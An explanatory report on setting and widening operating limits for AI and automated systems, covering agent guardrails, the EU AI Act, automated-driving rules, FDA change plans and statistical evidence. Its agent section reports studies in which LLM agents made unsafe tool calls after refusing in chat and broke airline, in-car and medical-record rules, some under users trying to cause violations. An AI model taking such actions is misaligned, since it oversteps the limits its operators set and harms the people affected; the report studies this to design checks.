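Platforms again raise the problem that users decide what the system is used for. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, and Hsu and colleagues accept that one profile for such a platform would be too broad to mean much. They propose a baseline profile that sets upper limits for every agent on the platform. Software enforces a maximum autonomy tier, blocks some classes of action and keeps each session away from data it is not authorized to access.

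One agent that exceeds the ceiling disproves the claim for the whole platform and voids the profile of every agent that relies on it. The baseline gives no assurance that any of these agents does good work, but it is probably the most realistic kind of boundary for a general-purpose system, because the bank limits what an agent can do without having to predict what people will ask.

### Limits in code and limits in instructions

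A company can write an agent's limits into the model's instructions or build them into software that the agent cannot override. Instructions take little effort to write, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people control agents, notes that limits in natural-language rule files depend on the model's compliance. These limits resemble those in a car's manual, except that the system itself, rather than the driver, has to read and follow them.

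A model that accepts a limit in conversation may still break it when it acts. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They made each request once in plain chat and again with tools available, such as one for changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, it made an unsafe tool call for 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

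Adding safety reminders to the instructions lowered the figure from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma model, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen. The versions with tools also named the tool to use, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Even so, a company that tested only what these models write would overestimate how safely they act.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, compared the two kinds of limit directly. Their alternative to instructions is a "symbolic guardrail", ordinary code that checks each action before it happens. In an airline system, for example, the code might stop the agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed.

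Of the 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security examined, 61% had no safety rules for the agent at all, and another 24% had only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Five had rules that applied to all of an agent's tasks and were precise enough to check. All five were for agents with a narrow job, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. This fits the objection that open-ended use is hard to bound, but it doesn't prove that nobody could write such rules for general-purpose agents, because benchmarks reflect what interests researchers.

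Next, they examined rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%), and simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93. The medical rules came from a language model, not hospital staff, so the share code could enforce in a real hospital might differ.

Finally, they ran the agents with and without the checks, and included the full rules in the instructions both times.

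| Agent | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, users trying to cause violations | 62% | – | – |

With the checks on, no run broke a rule, because the code blocks every action that would break one and Hong and colleagues counted only rules that code can enforce. The checks also did not stop the agents from finishing their work, which is a more informative result. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical agents but too small to distinguish from chance for the airline agents. The gains probably occurred because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something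 else.

Giving the agent narrower tools also reduced rule-breaking. The medical agent broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs when it could send any web request, compared with 23% when it had eight specific tools.

GPT-5 broke far fewer airline rules than GPT-4o, and newer models may break even fewer. But if a company cannot tolerate a single wrongly cancelled ticket, a ten-line check helps it more than a model that is right 99% of the time.

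A check written in code is only as reliable as the information it uses. In the airline test, the check compares the ticket's owner with a customer ID that the model supplies. If a caller tricks the model into supplying someone else's ID, the check passes. A stronger design would take the ID from the customer's login.

Code also can't enforce every rule. Hong and colleagues found no way to enforce in code rules against inventing facts, rules about tone, rules that need common sense, or some rules about the order of steps. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A programmer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would also block it for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

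The same division applies to the anti-money-laundering agent. Code can stop it from freezing an account or filing a report, but a model or the analyst must still judge whether it has invented a fact or taken on trade-based laundering, which is outside its limits.

### Carrying the method into military command

Military command and control, the work of directing forces, is a much harder test of the idea. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out how much such testing could show.

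They conclude that testers cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but may be able to support narrow ones, such as that commanders can trust an agent in a limited role, like planning or advising, under stated assumptions. To test such a claim, they would borrow the pairing of an ODD with behaviour competencies that Stettinger and colleagues applied to high-risk AI. Testers would declare the mission's conditions, then sample scenarios from them.

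Richard and colleagues name two limitations. First, the conditions of a military operation are contested and hard to describe in advance, whereas a carmaker can state most of a car's conditions in terms of weather, road types and speeds. Second, the setting is adversarial, so an enemy who learns that an agent handles false radar reports badly will send it more of them.

Deliberate opposition undermines test statistics as well as the list of conditions. The shuttle's 30,000 trips without a failure support a claim about future trips only if those trips resemble the earlier ones. An enemy chooses the conditions and can repeat any that make the system fail. Banks face a milder version of this problem, because money launderers change their methods once banks learn to spot them.

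Sorting actions into classes is also less reliable in military command. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit protecting the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who groups both as "reassign a unit" might test only the harmless one. Sorting by reversibility would separate the two only if the tester also considered timing, since an order that is easy to reverse in the morning may be impossible to reverse an hour later.

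An agent's memory can also make test results out of date without any change that a checklist would catch. In another scenario, an agent tracks ships and passes its picture of them from one watch officer to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside observations, and both affect what it does later. The model, tools and permissions stay the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

In a profile like the one for banks, the one-month limit might be the only thing that forces a reassessment. Richard and colleagues recommend setting such expiry conditions and naming someone responsible for the uncertainty that testing can't remove.

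## Bright-line rules and flexible standards

Testing any system leaves some uncertainty, and someone has to decide how much to accept. A regulator can do this with a **bright-line rule**, a limit fixed in advance that applies in all circumstances, such as "no drone deliveries in wind above 10 m/s". It can also set a **flexible standard**, a goal such as "no deliveries that pose an unreasonable risk", and judge case by case whether an operator has met it.

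### What each form costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. A regulator does this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court or inspector does it for a standard afterwards, so everyone subject to the standard has to predict the answer. A rule therefore costs more to make, but a standard costs more each time someone applies it.

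Suppose the research behind the wind limit would cost a regulator £480,000 more than writing the standard "no unreasonable risk". Suppose also that each decision costs £2,000 more under the standard, because an engineer has to assess the drone, the route and the forecast instead of reading a wind gauge. The rule is cheaper overall after more than 240 decisions (480,000 / 2,000). A large delivery company might make that many in a day, but a research team that flies a drone over a volcano twice a year would take 120 years to reach 240.

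The decisions also have to be similar enough for one rule to cover them. If 240 flights used 240 different aircraft and each needed its own research, writing rules would save nothing. A standard can turn into a rule over time. Once a court has decided that 12 m/s was too much for one model of drone, everyone else who flies that model knows that 12 m/s is over the limit.

Cost also affects compliance. An operator who can't afford a £2,000 assessment may guess whether a flight is safe, and has a financial incentive to guess that it is.

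### A wind limit that is wrong in both directions

A rule is **over-inclusive** when it forbids harmless acts and **under-inclusive** when it permits harmful ones. Most simple rules are both. Suppose a company plans 10,000 drone deliveries a year, and on 350 of them the drone would lose control. Wind causes most of these failures, but heavy parcels and gusts between tall buildings also contribute. The table compares three possible limits.

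| Wind limit | Safe flights grounded | Unsafe flights permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 1,870 | 20 |
| 10 m/s | 700 | 50 |
| 12 m/s | 200 | 150 |

Tightening the limit from 12 to 10 m/s grounds five safe flights for each unsafe one it prevents. Tightening it from 10 to 8 m/s grounds 39 safe flights for each unsafe one. If a cancelled delivery costs £100, the move to 8 m/s is worthwhile only if an unsafe flight does more than £3,900 of harm on average. That seems likely over a crowded street and less likely over empty fields.

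Under the standard, the company could also consider the parcel, the route and the gusts. If it judged 96% of both safe and unsafe flights correctly, it would ground 386 safe flights and permit 14 unsafe ones, fewer of each than under either the 8 or the 10 m/s limit. But the company earns money only when its drones fly. If this led it to approve 30% of the unsafe flights, it would permit 105 of them, about twice as many as under the 10 m/s limit. So the standard is better only if the company applies it honestly or somebody checks its decisions.

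A more detailed rule might also do well, for example 10 m/s for parcels under 1 kg and 8 m/s for heavier ones. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats a law's precision as separate from when someone supplies its content. It is therefore unfair to compare a crude rule with a careful standard and blame the difference on rules as such. An ODD can be a very precise rule, like the hospital shuttle's lower speed limit on wet roads. But each extra clause needs more research, and with the parcel rule the operator also has to weigh the parcels.

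### Arguments for fixed limits on AI

Courts often apply a standard only after harm has occurred, when they decide whether a risk was reasonable and order compensation. This is of little use if an AI system has helped someone to release a dangerous virus. Kaplow's analysis doesn't clearly favour standards here, because although catastrophes are rare, the decisions that could lead to one are common. A chatbot may receive requests about altering viruses every day, and many of them are similar enough for one rule to cover. A licence also applies in advance, so prevention doesn't require a ban on uses that some people have good reason to pursue, such as vaccine research. Outright bans make more sense for uses that almost nobody needs.

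Weighing harms against benefits also requires evidence. Even the hospital shuttle needed about 30,000 trips without a failure, and nobody can run that many trials of something that might cause a disaster. A fixed limit lets a regulator act without an estimate that would be mostly guesswork. But the same lack of evidence makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. A regulator who can't estimate the risk at either 8 or 10 m/s has no good reason to prefer one to the other. Weak evidence is therefore a better argument for a provisional limit with a review date than for a permanent one.

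AI developers face the same commercial pressure as the drone company, and more of it when a rival is about to release a product. A fixed limit takes the decision away from the people under pressure. Companies can still lobby over where the limit is set, and a well-connected one might get it set just high enough to allow its own product. But lobbying over a law usually meets some organised opposition, whereas pressure on a company's internal judgement returns with every release, and outsiders mostly can't see it.

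Bright lines are also easy to check. An inspector can compare a flight log with a 10 m/s limit in minutes. But the easiest things to measure may be only loosely related to the harm. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if the computation used to train it exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Computation is much easier to check than dangerous capability, but a better-designed model trained with less computation may be just as dangerous.

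### Arguments against them

The computing threshold also shows how rules become outdated. When legislators agreed on it in 2023, only the very largest models exceeded it, and developers have since learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The Act lets the European Commission change the figure without a new law, which works well for a numerical threshold, but prohibitions take longer to write. For example, apps that generate fake nude images of real people were available for years before the EU banned them.

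A company can also stop just short of a threshold, like the bank customer with the $9,500 cash deposits. This isn't always a problem. A drone operator who flies when the wind is 9.9 m/s and stays on the ground when it is 10.1 is doing what the regulator asked, and no harm follows if the limit is in the right place. It becomes evasion when the operator changes only the measurement, for instance by putting the wind gauge in a sheltered yard. A general duty not to fly dangerously can catch some of these cases, but then someone again has to judge them one at a time.

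The benefits that a rule blocks are harder to see than accidents. If an 8 m/s limit cancels a delivery of blood that would have arrived safely, nobody investigates. Legislators can write exceptions in advance, as in the AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education but allows them for medical or safety reasons. But each exception returns some judgement to the company. An employer who monitors call-centre staff for signs of stress may well describe it as a safety measure.

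Bright lines are most convincing where the harm is severe, few people have a good reason to cross the line, and something measurable closely tracks the danger. The case for banning nudification apps is strong on all three grounds. A fixed limit on training computation is much harder to justify, so the Act sensibly uses the figure to trigger duties rather than to forbid the model.

### Prohibitions and duties in the EU AI Act

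Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices regardless of safeguards. The first bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build a facial-recognition database, even if the company can show that the database is secure and accurate. A further ban, on nudification apps, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

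Some of the other prohibitions are less clear-cut. The Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so someone has to assess the harm. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, but national law can allow it for narrow purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. The police then need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases.

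The Act sets duties for high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Software intended to rank job applicants is high-risk, while software intended to correct the spelling in job advertisements is not, even if both use the same language model. The provider of a high-risk system will have to reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. "Acceptable" and "appropriate" are flexible standards, so what they require will depend on the case.

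Several of the duties closely resemble writing an ODD. The provider's data must suit the setting where people will use the system, including its geography. The instructions must state the intended purpose and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the organisation using the system must follow those instructions. On their own, the instructions only state a limit.

The provider also writes the intended purpose, so it has some control over which duties apply. A company might describe a tool that ranks applicants as one that merely "organises" them. The Act partly addresses this. Legislators softened the high-risk list with a standard that exempts a listed system from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task. To stop companies from abusing that standard, they added a rule that denies the exemption to any system that profiles people.

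### A UN regulation that relies on a safety case

The UN's new rules for automated driving leave much more to judgement. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted them on 24 June 2026 as a Global Technical Regulation (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139). Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the regulation as a shift from prescriptive rules to a more flexible, outcome-based model. An automated car must pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, normally gives an unresponsive driver 10 seconds before the car may begin to stop. The draft of the new regulation required that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no numerical performance limits in it.

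The maker has to show that its tests cover the ODD it describes. UN Regulation 185, a companion text for countries that approve vehicles before sale, requires the safety case to explain how the maker chose scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", according to paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The safety case must also give the metrics and targets the maker used to decide what was reasonable. Some scenarios must require the car to start a fallback. Assessors consider the results from simulation, test tracks and roads together, and the evidence has to include foreseeable conditions at and beyond the boundary.

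Ordinary driving records include few conditions of that kind, so a mileage total would clearly not be enough evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence at all, but this goes too far because road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors consider.

The maker chooses the coverage metric and the target. Makers also have no common list of attributes to choose from, because the drafting group left a taxonomy for describing ODDs to a later phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One maker could divide rain into five bands and another into two, and both could report 100% coverage. The assessor would have to notice that the first maker's figure is stronger evidence of coverage.

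The comparison with a human driver is also open to interpretation. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for makers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and does not treat any approach as better than the others. A maker might use crash statistics or a model of how fast an attentive person brakes, and a car could pass one comparison but fail the other.

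In May 2026, SAE International proposed guidance on problems that appear after a car is on the road. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if it was frequent and severe enough within the declared ODD. This is fair to a maker whose car stops safely in snow it was never meant to handle. But it makes the standard depend on a boundary that the maker sets. If Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway lanes under such a rule, the company could have argued that a closed lane was outside the ODD and that the incidents did not count.

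A flexible standard also needs someone to apply it. EU authorities approve vehicles before sale, so an official can read the safety case and ask for more evidence. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. "No unreasonable risk" fits badly into that system, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the UN text into its regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026 NHTSA began consulting on an update to its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases and work zones. China has kept more of the prescriptive approach. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, its representative said in January that the national regulation builds on the UN draft with additional and more detailed provisions.

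Authorities are already starting to fill in the details of the UN standard. In October 2026, a series of workshops began where they and the industry can compare interpretations. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, had found some requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessments with no matching requirement. Because the countries reached agreement without settling the numbers, their authorities now have to work many of them out, a burden that Kaplow's analysis predicts.

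A flexible framework can still include fixed rules. The EU's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles also relies on showing that there is no unreasonable risk. According to a summary by DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, the system must recognise its ODD and the limits of that ODD. After a crash, it may resume driving only when an operator, on board or remote, has approved it. This rule applies however good the maker's safety case is.

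### Three layers

A regulator or company can combine bright-line rules and flexible standards by dividing possible uses into three layers. An **outer line** marks uses that are forbidden to everyone. An ODD defines the **inner domain**, the conditions in which evidence supports ordinary use. A **conditional band** between them covers uses that are allowed only if extra conditions hold. The AI Act's treatment of live facial recognition already has such a band, and a bank's list of prohibited actions for an agent is an outer line on a small scale.

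The drone company could use a band in place of a single wind limit. Flights in wind of up to 8 m/s would be in the inner domain, and flights above 10 m/s would be over the outer line. Of the 1,200 flights planned for wind between those speeds, 1,170 would be safe and 30 unsafe. Suppose the company allows flights in this band only with parcels under 1 kg and on routes away from tall buildings, and that these conditions permit 900 of the safe flights and 6 of the unsafe ones. Across all wind speeds, the company would ground 970 safe flights and permit 26 unsafe ones over the year. This is nearly as safe as the 8 m/s limit, with about half as many needless cancellations.

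The extra conditions should reflect how severe a failure would be as well as how likely it is. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines AI models that interpret a road scene and plan the car's path. Errors stay within a set budget up to the same threshold of disturbance for stop signals and for passing, but they tend to be severe with stop signals and mild with passing. The paper therefore proposes recording both the threshold and the rate of severe errors in the ODD. Close to the threshold, a car might slow down slightly if it is passing, but hand over control or stop if it is at a stop signal.

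By default, an unlisted use should go into the band and not be allowed until someone has written conditions for it, in keeping with a restrictive ODD.

The table applies the layers to two invented systems. One recommends doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the body and that can damage them. The other scores applications for personal loans.

| Layer | Dosing tool | Lending model |
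|---|---|---|
| Inner domain | Adults with stable kidney function; a doctor confirms each dose | Loans of up to €10,000 to salaried applicants with two years of repayment history |
| Conditional band | Patients whose kidney function is changing; a pharmacist reviews each dose and a laboratory checks the drug level in the blood | Self-employed applicants and those with a shorter history; a loan officer decides and the model only advises |
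| Outer line | The software never starts or changes an infusion itself | No use of social scores that the AI Act prohibits |

### Where the layers blur in medicine

The outer line is the easiest of the dosing tool's limits to enforce, because the hospital can leave the software unconnected to the infusion pumps. Article 5 contributes very little here, so the hospital or the medical-device regulator has to draw the line. The line can still weaken in practice if doctors, like the bank analyst, approve every recommendation without reading it.

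The boundary between the inner domain and the band is harder to apply. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which can take a day or more to rise after the kidneys begin to fail. During that time, the patient belongs in the band but the software still places them in the inner domain. The hospital could move patients into the band as soon as they have a warning sign, such as very low blood pressure. This would catch more cases of kidney failure early, but it would also send the pharmacist many patients whose kidneys are fine.

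Closing the band is also not always safer. Suppose that, for patients in the band, the tool on its own recommends a seriously wrong dose 4% of the time. A pharmacist's review reduces this to 1%, and a doctor working without the tool makes such an error 3% of the time. When no pharmacist is available, the hospital is right to close the band and leave the decision to the doctor. But if an improved tool made such errors only 2% of the time on its own, closing the band would harm patients. The hospital can't tell which case applies unless it also measures how often its doctors make these errors without the tool.

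### Where the layers blur in lending

For the lending model, even the outer line contains a standard. The AI Act bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Missed loan payments clearly relate to a new loan, but it is less clear whether an applicant's posts about gambling do, and a court may have to decide. The lender could avoid the question by allowing only named sources of data, such as income and repayment records. This is a true bright line, but it is over-inclusive because it also excludes useful evidence, such as ten years of punctual rent payments that might have qualified an applicant with no credit history.

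A broker could get around the €10,000 limit by splitting a client's €16,000 request into two applications for €8,000, each of which would be in the inner domain. The lender can apply the limit to the total of a customer's loans over the past year, but it may not learn in time about a loan from another bank.

A change of purpose is the hardest to detect. The AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts software for detecting financial fraud. If a bank buys a fraud detector and its loan officers start refusing applicants with high fraud scores, the bank has turned an exempt system into a high-risk one and taken on the duties of a provider, possibly without its legal department knowing. A runtime monitor that checks the model's inputs would not detect the change, because the inputs are the same. To keep the detector within its intended purpose, the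 bank has to control which staff can see the scores and what they may do with them.

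## Changing the boundary after deployment

A system's use can widen without anyone deciding that it should, as when a bank's loan officers start using scores from its fraud detector. A maker can also widen a boundary on purpose, for example because a hospital wants its shuttle to run after dark. The limit remains effective only if someone decides what evidence the change needs before anyone is waiting for the answer.

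A workable procedure states in advance which changes the maker may request, what evidence each one needs, who decides and how to reverse it. For the hospital shuttle, it might look like this:

| Change | Evidence | Who decides | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten any limit | None | The operator, immediately | Apply to widen it again |
| Raise the rain limit from 7.6 to 10 mm/h | Braking tests on a wet track, then supervised trips in such rain | The town's safety officer | Restore the old limit remotely the same day |
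| Run at night | A separate trial of night trips | The town, after an independent review | Return to daylight hours and bring back the night bus |
| Leave the mapped route | Not open to change | Nobody | – |

Tightening a limit is deliberately easier than widening it, because a limit that is too tight usually causes delays, while one that is too loose can lead to injury. Any widening also needs a plan for reversing it. If the hospital sells its night bus in the first week of the shuttle's night service, stopping that service in the tenth week will be very hard.

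### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than software that is retrained twice a year. A **predetermined change control plan** lets the maker describe future changes in its original application, so that the FDA can review them together. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022.

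FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, including the results the updated model must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks. The maker can release an update without another submission if it is on the list and passes its tests, but has to keep the old version if the update fails.

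One example in the guidance is software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. A plan could let the maker retrain this software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still catches as many real emergencies. If the retrained software could also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, the maker would have to make a new submission before advertising this ability, even if the predictions were excellent.

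Plans have to keep a device within its intended use because the FDA's original judgement depended on that use. A skin-cancer classifier that misses 5% of cancers may be acceptable when a dermatologist also examines the mole. If it were sold to patients for use at home, it would still miss 5%, but nobody would catch the mistakes. More accuracy tests on photographs could not settle whether home use was acceptable.

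In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, an early example of a device with a plan for later changes to its software. It tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of an adult's heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and in 98.8% of patients the pictures were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. The FDA's rules for this type of device require the maker to state how large a change could significantly affect safety, and to specify the tests and pass marks for smaller changes. Guiding scans of children would probably need a new submission, because the evidence and the authorised use concern adults.

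The guidance in force in 2026 is the version the FDA reissued in August 2025. It covers the three main routes by which devices reach the American market, and its recommendations are not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission.

A plan can still let through an update that makes the software no better if the maker tests enough of them. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The protocol should therefore require fresh test data and a record of every failed attempt.

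### Adding roads, speeds and hours in California

California's DMV lets companies widen their use of automated vehicles in stages. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy driverless vehicles commercially. The minimum for each testing stage is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

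The text of the rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires the company to certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the stated ODD. Once it has a deployment permit, it needs approval before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road
- adds a geographic area
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph
- removes a restriction, such as one on weather
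- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

For each of these, the company pays $3,275 and submits an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation. It must also drive at least 25,000 more test miles with a light vehicle or 250,000 with a heavy one. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that an amendment needs fewer miles than a first permit because it builds on evidence the company has already supplied. The DMV considers the whole application, not just the mileage, and approves the change if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

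This minimum is weak evidence by itself. A company that drives 25,000 miles without a failure can conclude from the zero-failure calculation only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 8,300 miles, with 95% confidence. The company must drive those miles throughout the intended ODD, but the rules set no minimum for the new part, so a company that wants to add night driving could drive most of them by day. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence about night driving.

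The rules also make it easier to reverse a decision. Previously, the DMV could only stop a company from operating altogether. It can now remove an area, a road type, certain weather or certain hours from the permit, reduce the fleet, or require a safety driver. It can do this immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company gets the restriction lifted by submitting data to show how it has fixed the problem.

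Widening a boundary can take several steps, as Waymo's expansion in California shows. The DMV approved a larger area in 2025, and the California Public Utilities Commission approved passenger service there on 14 August 2026. Waymo planned to expand gradually, with San Diego next (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). Three months later, the DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026).

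### Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union

Both American schemes rely on the maker being able to collect evidence before it asks to widen the boundary. A **regulatory sandbox** is a programme that lets a company collect such evidence under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan.

The EU AI Act gives companies in a regulatory sandbox only limited relief. If a company follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act. A company developing certain systems in the public interest may also, under strict conditions, reuse personal data collected for another purpose. But companies must still compensate anyone they harm, and the Act's prohibitions still apply. If testing creates a serious risk that the company can't reduce, the authority can stop the testing.

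A sandbox doesn't widen a system's permitted use after the trial ends. The company receives a report on what it did and learned, which the bodies that assess its product have to take into account, but it still has to meet the Act's ordinary requirements before it can sell the system.

The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office set up a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies.

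The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. If a national sandbox opens on the last permitted day, a company that enters that day will have four months before the first set of duties applies. Until then, most makers of high-risk systems gain little from protection from fines, and the regulator's advice is probably the main benefit.

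The amendments also allow more testing in real conditions outside sandboxes. The Act normally limits each test to six months, which can be extended once for another six, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, welcomes the change but praises the EU-wide sandbox only on the condition that small firms can get in.

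There is little evidence yet that AI sandboxes make products safer. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, which helped it write guidance for other companies. The best measurements come from British finance, where Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms entering the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the following two years. This is good evidence that investors value a place in a sandbox, but we can learn very little from it about whether customers were harmed less.

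### The hospital shuttle asks to run at night

The hospital shuttle's ODD requires at least 2,000 lux, so the shuttle runs only by day. Suppose it has completed 60,000 daylight trips without a failure, where a collision that only a safety driver prevented counts as a failure. Its daytime failure rate is then below 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. The hospital now wants to add ten trips a night for staff on late shifts, under the original limit of 1 failure in 10,000 trips.

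Let *p*_d be the failure rate by day and *p*_n the rate at night. The chance of the record so far is:

(1 − *p*_d)⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − *p*_n)⁰ = (1 − *p*_d)⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The shuttle has made no night trips, so its record can't be used to estimate its failure rate at night. The record would be just as likely if the shuttle failed on every night trip as if it failed on none.

The maker could point out that the shuttle has the same brakes, steering and map at night, and the daylight evidence on how quickly it stops from 25 km/h does still apply. But daylight trips don't show whether its camera can pick out a person in a dark coat at night. The maker might then propose counting each daylight trip as a fraction of a night trip. The limit requires about 30,000 trips without a failure. If a daylight trip counts as half a night trip, the shuttle needs no night trips. If it counts as a tenth, the shuttle needs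 24,000. The daylight record can't show which fraction is right, even though the fraction determines how many night trips are needed.

The maker therefore needs a separate trial at night. One shuttle making ten trips a night would take more than eight years to complete 30,000, so suppose the maker pools results from five similar routes and gets 50 trips a night. It can choose a trial that allows no failures or a longer one that allows a few:

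| Failures allowed | Night trips needed | Time | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 20 months | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 2.6 years | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3.4 years | 39% |

The maker has to choose a row before the first trip. Suppose it plans for no failures, but the shuttle fails on trip 20,000 and the maker then switches to the second row. Allowing that switch gives the shuttle a second way to pass. If the shuttle's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 trips, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

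Suppose the maker chooses the second row. After one failure, it pauses the trial to find the cause. A second failure halts the expansion. So does any collision that the safety driver fails to prevent, because the trial is acceptable only if the driver can step in. If the maker retrains the model, the count goes back to zero.

These rules would stop a bad system quickly. A shuttle that failed on 1 in 500 night trips would have its second failure after 1,000 trips on average, or 20 nights. If safety drivers prevented 90% of collisions, the expected number of collisions by then would be 0.2. The maker could reduce the danger further by starting at 10 km/h, since the braking distance from that speed is 16% of the distance from 25 km/h.

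California's minimum of 10,000 miles for an amendment covering low-speed vehicles would be much easier to meet. That is about 5,400 trips on this 3 km route. Even if the shuttle made all of them at night without a failure, they would only show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,800 trips.

Retraining the model on night pictures may also weaken the daytime evidence, because the 60,000 daylight trips were made with the old model. The maker could keep the old model for daylight and use the new one below 2,000 lux, but it would then have to test switching between them at dusk, when the light may cross that level several times in a few minutes.

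### Widening until the limit means nothing

A maker can present each request as small by comparing it with the last one. The Space Shuttle's engineers had designed the seals in its booster rockets not to erode. After boosters came back with eroded seals, NASA and its contractor began to accept some erosion because earlier flights had survived it. In January 1986, they launched Challenger at about 2 °C. The coldest previous launch had been at about 12 °C. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died. The earlier flights provided no evidence about seals that cold, just as the hospital shuttle's daylight trips provide none about trips in the dark.

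The best protection against small changes adding up is to compare each one with a fixed starting point. If each update to a device may have a failure rate 10% higher than the last version's, seven updates can raise the rate by 95%. Requiring the maker to compare each update with the original limits the total rise to 10%. American law has a similar rule for devices with change control plans. A maker that seeks approval for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version of the existing device that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

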